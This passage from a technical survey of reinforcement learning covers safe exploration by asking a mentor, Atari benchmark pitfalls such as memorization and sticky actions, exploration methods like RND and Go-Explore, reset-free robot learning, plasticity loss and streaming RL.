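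In the second, the agent asks in unfamiliar states. For a run of this length, the theorem sets the distance threshold at 0.001. The agent goes ahead with a proposed action only if the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most 0.001 away, so each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the probability of a catastrophe, and the total for the run is at most 0.32. If all states lie between 0 and 1 and there are two actions, the rule requires only about 2,000 additional questions, because records of the same action soon cover the whole interval.

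The third reduction extends the result from safety to reward without changing the algorithm. The agent never uses its rewards, so the bound holds for every kind of harm that satisfies local generalization, including "ending up in worse states than the mentor would have". The agent's probability of being in any given set of states therefore differs from the mentor's by at most about 0.32 at any step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about 0.32 points per step, or 316,000 over the run. For a run of 100 million steps, the bound on the loss per step falls to 0.1.

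In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithms and factors that depend on L, the mentor's possible policies and the range of states. Their averages per step therefore tend to zero. The theorem allows traps and infinitely many states, and the agent is never reset. Regret is measured against a mentor who starts in the same state but then acts separately, so falling into a trap adds to the regret here too. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier result of this kind for infinitely many states.

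The mentor's policy must also belong to a known set that is simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that some such condition is necessary. Without it, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Rules such as "cross gaps up to some width" are simple, but an adversary who chose every gap exactly could still force endless mistakes, so for such rules the theorem also requires some randomness in the next state.

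### Where the assumptions can fail

Plaut and colleagues' agent is only as good as its mentor. If the mentor regularly falls into gaps, an agent that does the same has no regret. Kosoy's agent and Mentee can both outperform their mentors, but they also rely on the mentor to explore safely.

The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. A surgeon watching an AI operate could realistically do this, but Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor. They study an agent that can instead abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. They assume that acting is beneficial in a familiar situation and that its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation. If all situations are far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero.

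Caution can work if the situations come from a fixed distribution. The algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and it stops acting in any small region where the data show that acting does harm. When each situation is described by a single number, the algorithm's regret over T steps grows as T^(2/3) · (ln T)², plus the rewards it misses by abstaining beyond that distance. Ignoring constants, it takes more than 10 million steps for this bound to become better than what the agent could guarantee by always abstaining. The approach also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

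Distances between states must also reflect differences in danger, and whether they do depends on how the states are encoded, as with the spots on an X-ray. If every gap over 5 cm is fatal and every smaller one is harmless, no finite L satisfies local generalization, and the borrowed advice in step 7 destroys the robot. The agent doesn't need to know L or a suitable encoding, but it needs exact distances to earlier states. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

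In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents can tell when they need help. They trained agents on one set of tasks, then gave them changed versions and a simulated expert who could take over, with a penalty for using it. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation, and no method was best in more than three. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, was among the most successful methods. In ten environments, simple measures of the agent's confidence in its next action clearly beat a neural network trained to detect unfamiliar inputs. Current methods also fell well short, in ten environments, of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks.

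These tasks were episodic, so failing to ask for help only lowered the score. Asking at random can produce a good average score, but it would leave an agent without help at some of the steps where a mistake is fatal.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state. When it can't, detecting unfamiliar states is even harder. If snow covers a gap, the gap may look to the robot exactly like level ground where the mentor drove ahead, and the robot will drive ahead without asking for help.

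Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. With L and the other factors set to 1, the bound on the additional risk of catastrophe over a whole run is T^(−1/(2n+2)). It is lower for longer runs because the theorem then sets a stricter threshold. The bound falls to 1 percent for a run of 10⁸ steps when n = 1, but only for a run of 10⁴⁴ steps when n = 10. One reason is that the agent starts with no data and learns only from its questions, so it has to ask for help throughout the state space. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could improve the bounds significantly.

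## Experiments on Atari games: what the benchmark leaves out

Learning can take far fewer steps in practice than in the worst case. The worst-case bound for states that consist of ten numbers is 10⁴⁴ steps, but programs have learned to play video games from screens of 33,600 pixels in far fewer. How much this success implies for other environments depends on which of the usual assumptions the games satisfy.

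The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced in 2013, runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator. The agent receives the screen image and chooses one of 18 joystick actions up to 60 times a second, though most agents repeat each action for four or five frames. Its reward is the change in the score. Researchers could run the same algorithm on dozens of games. Machado and colleagues consider it an advantage that someone other than the researchers designed these games, and designed them for human players. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the ALE as a bridge between toy grid worlds and real robots.

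The deep Q-network (DQN) made the benchmark famous. Its first version learned seven games in 2013, and the 2015 version learned 49 from the pixels and the score. It trains on random samples of its stored past experience, and it calculates its learning targets with a second copy of the network that changes only once every 10,000 updates. Training on one game took 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. DQN reached at least three quarters of a human's score in only 29 of the 49 games, although *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with human-level play in all of them.

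### Four frames of memory

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. DQN therefore receives the last four frames together, a technique called frame stacking. Leike claims that this makes every game in the ALE fully observable except Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground maze. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, looked through the 49 games used to test DQN and could not identify any that were partially observable given four frames.

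Leike seems to be right that Montezuma's Revenge is partially observable. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) points out that the screen shows how many keys the player holds, but not where they came from, how many the player has already used or which doors are open. *POPGym* (2023) instead calls the game "near-fully observable" because it displays the score and inventory, but such a game can still hide a few important facts.

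Leike's claim may not hold for some other games. Pitfall! has 255 rooms and shows one at a time, so four frames don't reveal which treasures the player has already collected elsewhere. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) considers a POMDP the most natural model for Atari games in general, because the full state is in the console's memory, registers and timers. But much of that hidden information may not affect the best action. For games that mainly test reactions, four frames are probably almost enough.

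Hausknecht and Stone also built an agent with its own memory. They replaced one layer of DQN with a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, and showed the agent a single frame at a time. Over nine games, it did about as well as DQN did with four frames at a time. It scored much higher in Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and much lower in Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923).

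"Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs" describes a harder version of Pong in which each frame has a 50 percent chance of being blank. An agent given the last four frames would see fewer than two usable images 31 percent of the time, too few to work out the ball's direction. With ten frames, this would happen only 1 percent of the time. Both a ten-frame DQN and a recurrent agent given one frame at a time learned to play this version. Agents trained on normal games all scored lower on flickering ones, but the recurrent agent kept more of its score.

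These experiments test memory over a fraction of a second, not over the minutes that may pass between finding a key and using it. Higher scores with memory also don't prove that hidden information was the problem. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) reports that in simulated robot tasks, recurrent networks with partial information often beat memoryless networks with full information. Burda and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge, recurrent agents did worse than non-recurrent ones when the discount factor was 0.99 but better when it was 0.999.

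### Memorized games and sticky actions

The original ALE is deterministic. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always have the same result, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called the Brute. It keeps a separate entry for every history of actions and observations, repeats the best sequence it has found, and occasionally tries a random change. Such a table is normally useless, but the Brute can reproduce any history exactly because the console is deterministic and can be reset. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

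Their remedy is *sticky actions*. At every frame, the emulator has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This barely affects an agent that reacts to the screen. If the agent holds each action for four frames, a new action has only a 0.4 percent chance of having no effect in that time. But a memorized sequence with 100 changes of action has only about a 3 × 10⁻¹³ chance of running exactly on time.

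The table shows average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN's scores hardly change, so it had not simply memorized these five games. Its designers had tried to prevent memorization by starting each test with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing. But the rest of the game is still deterministic, so methods like the Brute still work. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that switching from this older test to sticky actions can lower scores substantially.

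Sticky actions add a little partial observability, because the next state depends on which action the emulator last carried out, and the screen doesn't show this. The rooms, enemies and rules still stay the same in every episode. Some researchers still turn sticky actions off. *TopoExplore* (2026), for example, uses deterministic games and reads the player's position from the console's memory.

### Lost lives and instant restarts

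During DQN's training, each episode ended as soon as the agent lost a life, not only when the game was over. This might teach the agent to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues advise against the practice because it uses game-specific information and can even reduce performance.

Burda and colleagues measured how the restart affects exploration in Montezuma's Revenge. They gave agents a bonus for unfamiliar screens and no reward for points. Agents that also counted bonuses from later games found more rooms than agents that counted only the bonuses they could collect before the game was over. The latter probably became too cautious because they treated the end of the game as the end of all reward. For the other agents, as for a human player, dying meant only having to play the first part again.

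The researchers did not treat points this way, because an agent could then collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat the cycle forever.

Once the agents trained by Burda and colleagues had collected all the points they knew how to get, they would also seek danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these moments remain unfamiliar because they are hard to reach. This does no lasting harm in a game, but in an environment with traps, the same bonus for unfamiliar states could draw an agent to the places where exploration is most dangerous.

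The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Each key works only once, and the final room lies behind two doors. An agent that uses its keys on the first doors it finds collects points immediately but is then trapped, unable to finish the level until a new episode starts and all the keys are available again.

### Why epsilon-greedy failed in Montezuma's Revenge

DQN, which explores with epsilon-greedy, scored nothing in this game. The first reward is for picking up a key, and the player has to get past several obstacles to reach it. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that this takes about 70 decisions.

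Single random actions rarely add up to anything useful at this speed. Defazio and Graepel (2014) observed in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* that exploratory moves in Space Invaders made the ship jitter around one spot and very rarely took it across the screen. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air and dive again, epsilon-greedy exploration never produced the whole maneuver.

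The task is still much easier than the worst case. If only one sequence of 70 actions led to the key, a random player would need about 10⁸⁸ attempts. According to Burda and colleagues, a random player finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps, because many sequences lead to it. Over 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions, it would find the key on the order of a hundred times.

DQN probably did worse than this for two reasons. Most of the time it follows its current estimates, which contain no information about a key it has never reached. It also trains on uniform samples of past experience, so a rare success would be a tiny part of what it learns from. Later algorithms reached about 2,500 points without special exploration methods, which suggests that exploration was only part of the problem.

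### Novelty bonuses and saved states

In a small MDP, an agent can count its visits to each state and receive a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, for example 1/√n after n visits. Such counts are useless if almost every screen is new. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues therefore introduced pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a screen is from how often the agent has seen similar ones. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, DQN explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

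Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to predict the first's output for the screens the agent sees, and its prediction error is the exploration bonus. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as similar ones recur.

With sticky actions, an agent that got a bonus for failing to predict the next screen learned to walk back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND. The output of RND's first network is a fixed function of the current screen, so this kind of randomness does not produce a lasting bonus.

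Ecoffet and colleagues took another approach in Go-Explore:

1. The program groups similar screens into cells and keeps an archive of the cells it has reached.
2. It picks a cell and restores the emulator to a saved state there.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with the actions that led to them.
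5. Once it has found high-scoring sequences, it trains a neural network to match or beat them with sticky actions turned on.

The program explores at random, but it never has to repeat a difficult route to reach the point where exploration becomes useful. This is close to being able to try any action in any state on demand, so the long chains that epsilon-greedy fails on become easy.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Sticky actions in the final test | Restores saved states |
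|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 | Yes | No |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,700 | – | No | No |
| *Average human* | 4,753 | 6,464 | – | – |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore, cells from images | 43,791 | 6,954 | Yes | While exploring |
| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Yes | While exploring |
| Go-Explore with a learned return policy and game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 | Yes | No |

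Game knowledge here means the player's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys. The version in the last row learns to walk back to a chosen cell instead of restoring it. It still scored far above the human average, so saved states are not essential, although they make the search more efficient. Saved states are also not sufficient, since classical planning algorithms search with the emulator too but score 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method.

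Agent57, from 2020, was the first agent to beat the human average in all 57 games of the usual set. A controller adjusts how much it explores in each game, and it does not restore saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues object that its test was mostly deterministic and therefore easier than the standard one.

Results under stricter conditions are still much weaker. Lintunen and Machado tested ten of the hardest games with sticky actions, no information about lives and 200 million frames per game. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single copy of the game and discovers long sequences of behavior, called options, that take it to parts of the game that random actions rarely reach. In Private Eye, one option led it to a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to obtain. Even so, humans did at least as well as every agent in five of the ten games, and Lintunen and Machado know of no agent trained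 on a single copy that has scored above zero in Pitfall!.

### Why random exploration often works

Montezuma's Revenge is unusual among Atari games, and algorithms that explore at random do well in many of the others. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of 155 deterministic MDPs from popular benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 grid worlds. They limited each episode to between 10 and 200 steps. Some tables have tens of millions of states.

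With a complete table, they could calculate the exact Q-values of a policy that always acts at random. They then asked what would happen if an agent took the action with the highest of these values in every state. The robot on six squares can illustrate the idea. With a discount factor of 0.9, random play gives these values:

| Square | Best action | Its value if all later moves are random | Next-best action | Its value |
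|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Up | −3.5 | Down or left | −5.5 |
| A | Right | −3.1 | Up or left | −3.5 |
| B | Right | 2.8 | Up | −3.1 |
| C | Down | 10 | Up or right | 2.8 |

The values are far from those of the best policy, but they rank the best action first on every square. The same was true in 104 of the 155 MDPs. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 77 percent of those 104, compared with 29 percent of the others.

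Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It fixes one action at a time, starting with the first step of the episode. To choose each action, it plays m episodes for every possible sequence of the next k actions. In each episode, it repeats the actions already fixed, tries the sequence, and acts at random until the end. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward.

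With A actions and T steps per episode, GORP needs T² · Aᵏ · m steps in total. This equals T² · A^H if

H = k + log_A(m)

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and three actions, and GORP succeeds with k = 1 and m = 81. The effective horizon is then 1 + log₃ 81 = 5, and GORP needs 50² · 3⁵ = 607,500 steps. An algorithm that had to try half of all action sequences would need about 10²⁵ steps.

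The effective horizon is long when random play almost never reveals which action is better. If only one sequence of ten left-or-right choices earns a reward, random play after the correct first choice finds it with probability 1/512. That choice has the higher expected reward, but GORP needs about 355 tries of it for an even chance of seeing the reward at all. Delayed rewards are not always this hard for random exploration. If every correct choice adds a point, a few tries are enough, even if the agent receives all the points at the end.

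For each MDP that PPO solved, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the number of steps it needed with the number predicted by several theoretical bounds. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the bound based on the effective horizon, 0.26 for a bound based on optimism and 0.24 for the worst-case bound. A correlation of 1 would mean that a bound ranked the MDPs perfectly by difficulty. The effective horizon also predicted with 86 percent accuracy whether PPO would succeed at all, but its predictions of the number of steps were typically wrong by a factor of about 31.

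GORP finds a fixed sequence of actions, so it has the same weakness as the Brute. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added sticky actions to all 155 MDPs, and GORP solved only 26. Its new version, SQIRL, also explores at random but trains a neural network to predict the resulting rewards, so it can generalize between states. SQIRL solved 69 MDPs, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. The number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, and it never succeeded where both PPO and DQN failed.

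More than half of the sticky versions were also nearly solvable by acting greedily on the values of random play, so the explanation doesn't depend on determinism. How far the explanation extends beyond benchmarks is less certain. Researchers may have kept using these environments partly because their algorithms could make progress in them. The episodes were also short, although GORP and SQIRL were competitive with PPO and DQN in several full-length Atari games. SQIRL had an advantage in the main comparison because its k and m were tuned for each environment.

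### Exploration that needs a reset

The effective horizon measures how many steps random exploration takes, but not what happens to the agent on the way. On the six squares, random play from the start ends in the pit ten times out of eleven. The robot can learn the best path from these runs only because somebody puts it back at the start each time. In the example with 50 steps and three actions, GORP needs 12,150 episodes and a restart for each one.

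The Atari results are encouraging for problems with a good simulator, because developers can then provide restarts. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO received no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore produced policies that succeeded in 99 percent of trials. Go-Explore explored by restoring the simulator's state, which is impossible with a physical arm once it has dropped and broken the object.

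An emulator also pauses until the agent has chosen its next action, whereas a real console keeps running. In the Physical Atari experiments, for example, a robot has to move the joystick in time.

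## Experiments without resets: robots and continuing learning

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with three motors that move an ordinary Atari joystick. The game runs on a five-inch screen, and the agent sees it only through a camera. Patterns beside the picture signal the reward. The game is still emulated by the Arcade Learning Environment and restarts after every game over.

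The learning algorithm resembles DQN. It explores with epsilon-greedy at a fixed ε of about 1.6 percent and trains on stored experience, with the four latest samples in every batch of 16. About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the robot's response, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. This delay is close to a human reaction time, but the game advances about ten frames during it. The latest picture is therefore not the full state, because it doesn't show moves that are already under way. The network also receives a running average of its recent actions, which supplies some of this missing information.

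Javed and colleagues trained the agent from scratch for five and a half hours on each of six games and repeated every run at least four times. The agent improved in all six games. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The results aren't comparable with published Atari scores, because the screen shows only whether a reward is positive, negative or zero. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average over a run rose to almost two rewards a second. In Pong, it stayed below zero, so the agent lost more points than it won over the whole run.

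Javed and colleagues didn't test policies trained in simulation, so their experiments don't show how much delay and camera noise lower the score. They did test a much smaller change by moving each policy, after six hours of learning, to a second robot built to the same design. Performance dropped in all six games. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where they let the agent continue learning on the new robot, it improved again.

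Mechanical wear caused problems for the builders before it could affect the agent. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out, a plastic connector broke, and the joystick wore out because the robot moved it too abruptly. After the group switched to metal parts and smoother movements, the robots ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. A worn joystick would also violate the assumptions of an MDP, because the same action in the same state would no longer have the same effect.

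### When the world doesn't wait

A larger network may choose better actions but usually takes longer to do so. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divide a real-time agent's regret into three parts:

- *Learning*: the agent doesn't yet know the best policy.
- *Inaction*: the agent is still computing, and a preset default, such as repeating the last move, takes over.
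- *Delay*: the agent chose its action for a state that has since changed.

Suppose a network needs 100 milliseconds per decision and the game advances 60 times a second. If the agent finishes each decision before starting the next, it acts in one frame out of six. In the worst case, the default action is wrong in the other five, and regret from inaction grows in proportion to time, however much the agent learns.

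Riemer and colleagues propose running several copies of the network with staggered starts. With six copies, the agent can act in every frame, but each action is still based on a picture six frames old. The loss from this delay depends on how predictable the game is. If p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation, their worst-case bound on the loss is proportional to 1 − p⁶. This factor is zero in a deterministic game, 6 percent for p = 0.99 and 47 percent for p = 0.9. In real-time simulations of Game Boy games such as Pokémon and Tetris, the method allowed networks several orders of magnitude larger than before. The method wouldn't shorten the Atari robot's 165-millisecond delay, which comes from the screen, camera and motors.

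### A second policy to undo the first

The Atari robot can always start another game, but a robot that has closed a door can't practice closing it again until somebody opens it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) includes an experiment in which a simulated agent had to swing a ball into a cup. Without resets, an ordinary learner that had caught the ball earned the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup.

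Their solution is to train a second policy, the reset policy, which earns its reward by returning to the starting state. The two policies take turns:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The agent checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the reset policy receives 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value is roughly the probability of getting back.
3. If the value is below a threshold, the agent aborts the attempt and the reset policy takes over. Otherwise it carries out the action.
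4. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent calls for a manual reset.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. In a simulated task where an arm pushed a puck, the method matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

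The method reduces the number of accidents but can't prevent the first one. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to visit a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it.

### What rare resets do to learning

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EARL, a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks. The agent gets a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, whereas episodic training usually provides one every 100 to 1,000. After training, the researchers test the agent's policy in ordinary episodes from the usual starting states.

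The table shows final scores in three of the tasks, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Training | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare resets, ordinary algorithm | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare resets, second policy returns to the start | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Rare resets, second policy seeks unfamiliar states | 96 | 54 | 0 |
| Rare resets, gradually harder starting points | 98 | 94 | 2 |
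| A reset after every episode | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The special methods matched or beat episodic training at moving the mug, and one matched it at closing the door, but all of them failed with the peg. In the other three tasks, the best method without frequent resets scored below episodic training. In a simulated kitchen, for example, it scored −2,639, while episodic training scored 1,204.

Two simpler tests help explain the drop. A simulated cheetah that only has to run forward shouldn't need resets, but it learned much worse when they became rare. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the way each Q-value estimate relies on the next, forming a chain that can be 100,000 steps long without episodes. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps solved the problem. The same change didn't help a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish also had to get away from the target before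 it could practice again.

Resets also keep the agent where it can learn something useful. Without them, the robot in the mug task drifted into the corners of the table, and the peg got stuck around its goal. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, find that well-timed resets speed up learning and, in tabular tasks, don't change the policy the agent finally learns.

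Agents that learn without frequent resets can be more robust. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, the episodically trained policy lost 37 percent of its performance, while policies trained with rare resets lost 2 and 14 percent.

### A single life

A rescue robot may have only one chance to fetch something from a collapsed building. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced single-life reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to complete a task once, in one long trial without help. It can use earlier experience, but only from a somewhat different environment. In the paper's simulations, for example, a cheetah trained on flat ground meets hurdles, and an agent trained in still air meets a strong wind.

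The agent had up to 200,000 steps. Over four tasks with ten trials each, an ordinary algorithm that continued learning from its earlier training succeeded in 19 of the 40 trials. With an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which had worked in Montezuma's Revenge, it succeeded in 15. Chen and colleagues' method succeeded in 35. It rewards the agent for returning to states that resemble the most valuable ones in its earlier experience. This helps because an agent in an unfamiliar state can overestimate the value of moving even further from familiar ones, and no reset will bring it back.

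The agent in these experiments has a single life, but Chen and colleagues assume that it can recover from any mistake, so a trial fails only when the agent runs out of time.

### Pretrained robots in an untidy scene

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers first train it on human demonstrations and can then improve it with reinforcement learning. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models in simulation. The robot had 80 steps to put an object on a plate or other target, and then received the next instruction.

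| Steps between resets | Tasks between resets | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 4 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 0% | 2% |

Pretraining therefore didn't remove the need for resets, and it added a need to return the arm to its starting position. Demonstrations usually begin with the arm in the same position, so the models did worse when a task began wherever the last one had ended. Automatically moving the arm back raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every 320 steps, and by 10 points with resets every 2,560. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) saw the same effect on a real arm in *Practice Is Not Free*. Their policy for placing a cube failed five times out of five until the arm returned home between attempts.

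The larger obstacle in the simulation was that objects fell off the table or rolled out of reach, after which the robot could learn nothing. Wu and colleagues added a program that resets the scene whenever this happens, and the success rate rose from 14 to 64 percent. Resetting in these cases was still the best strategy when every method was allowed 1,000 resets. Training the robot to tidy up after itself, as in *Leave no Trace*, did not help, because tidying was as hard to learn as the original tasks and could also push objects out of reach.

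As in EARL, moderately rare resets helped. After training with a reset every four tasks, SpatialVLA succeeded in 64 percent of scenes with crowded objects, compared with 55 percent after episodic training.

Other methods also reduce the need for help. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent learn a model of its environment and practice inside it. In the real environment, the agent alternates between trying to reach the goal, the starting state and unfamiliar places. These agents beat earlier reset-free methods in seven of eight simulated tasks, without demonstrations or a reward from the environment. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a vision-language model runs the practice loop for a real robot.

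When a driving agent crashes, *ReBound* (2026) uses the value of the state after recovery, discounted by the time the recovery took. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a recovery of 100 steps, that value counts for 37 percent of its full amount. Treating the crash as the end of all reward would ignore everything the agent can do after recovering, while ignoring the recovery time would underestimate the loss.

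Practice takes time and attention even when most attempts succeed. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm alternates between placing a cube in a tray and taking it out again, so each task resets the other. In the three sessions with the simplest rule, which was to retry after every failure unless the cube was out of reach, 79 percent of attempts succeeded, but failures still took up 27 percent of the working time. Calling a person after two failures in a row didn't help, because another attempt was about as likely to succeed as any other. The policies were fixed during these sessions, so the experiment measures the time and attention that practice takes but not what the robot would learn from it.

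### Networks that stop learning

An agent that never stops learning can also lose plasticity, its network's ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested standard deep-learning methods on changing data, using ImageNet photographs and reinforcement-learning problems. The networks gradually became worse at learning until they learned no better than a shallow network, and this happened across many variations of the network and the algorithm. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million training steps. A run on the Atari robot has only about 150,000 steps, so it may be too short to reveal the problem.

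The survey lists three mechanisms of plasticity loss, which don't always occur together: some neurons stop responding to any input, the connection weights grow very large, and the network's internal features become less varied. Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but keeps replacing a few of the least useful neurons with new, random ones, so that some part of the network is always as adaptable as it was at the start. In their tests, this preserved plasticity.

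Researchers still disagree about what causes loss of plasticity. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write that many measurements correlate with it but that nobody has clearly identified its cause. In their experiments with PPO, the amount of random exploration had a significant effect.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped in the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But in the most difficult settings, unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure, so preserving plasticity is not enough to keep an agent learning.

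Loss of plasticity may also be less severe outside the laboratory. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most experiments switch abruptly between tasks, and shows that networks can keep their plasticity when the change is gradual. A joystick wears out gradually, but a move to another robot is an abrupt change.

### Using each experience once

Tabular Q-learning doesn't need to store past experience, but a neural network is much harder to train without doing so. Consecutive camera images are almost identical, and training on them one at a time tends to be unstable. This is one reason DQN and the Atari robot's agent draw random samples from a large store of past experience, which a small device may not have the memory to hold.

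In streaming reinforcement learning, the agent uses each experience for a single update and then discards it. Mohamed Elsayed and colleagues called the failure of deep networks under these conditions the "stream barrier", and in 2024 they largely overcame it by adjusting the size of each update and rescaling observations and rewards. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports stable learning in simulated control tasks and Atari games, using the same settings for all environments of the same type.

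Streaming agents still tend to need more experience than agents that can reuse it. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this gap by also training the network to predict its own future representations, so it learns more from each image. Elsayed's method was designed for fully observable environments, and *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) extends the approach to agents that need memory.

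Streaming agents have learned from scratch on real robots to reach for a target with an arm and to navigate with a Roomba. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes walking on four legs and handling objects as harder to learn this way.

### Protection built into the equipment

In most of these experiments, engineers removed the worst outcomes before learning began. In some of Yang and colleagues' tasks, walls around the table keep the block from falling off, and in others the simulator limits where the block can go. Wu and colleagues' program recognizes a hopeless scene by reading object positions directly from the simulator, which a real robot can't do. When Telrandhe and Sharma's cube is out of reach, a person puts it back.

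The Atari robot has a reflex, a program outside the learning agent that constantly checks the current in each motor. If the current exceeds 1.2 amperes, which usually means the motor is pushing against something that won't move, the program stops the movement and switches off the motor's force for a millisecond. The agent can therefore try any action without first learning which ones would damage the robot. Javed and colleagues suggest adding similar reflexes to other robots.

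This works because the robot can do little harm except to itself, and the motor current, which is easy to measure, shows when that is about to happen. A robot that handles glasses would need a different safeguard, since a glass can break without any unusual current in the motors. *Leave no Trace* wouldn't provide one, because it counts a broken wine glass and a block pushed out of reach as one manual reset each.

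## Experiments with language-model agents in unfamiliar games

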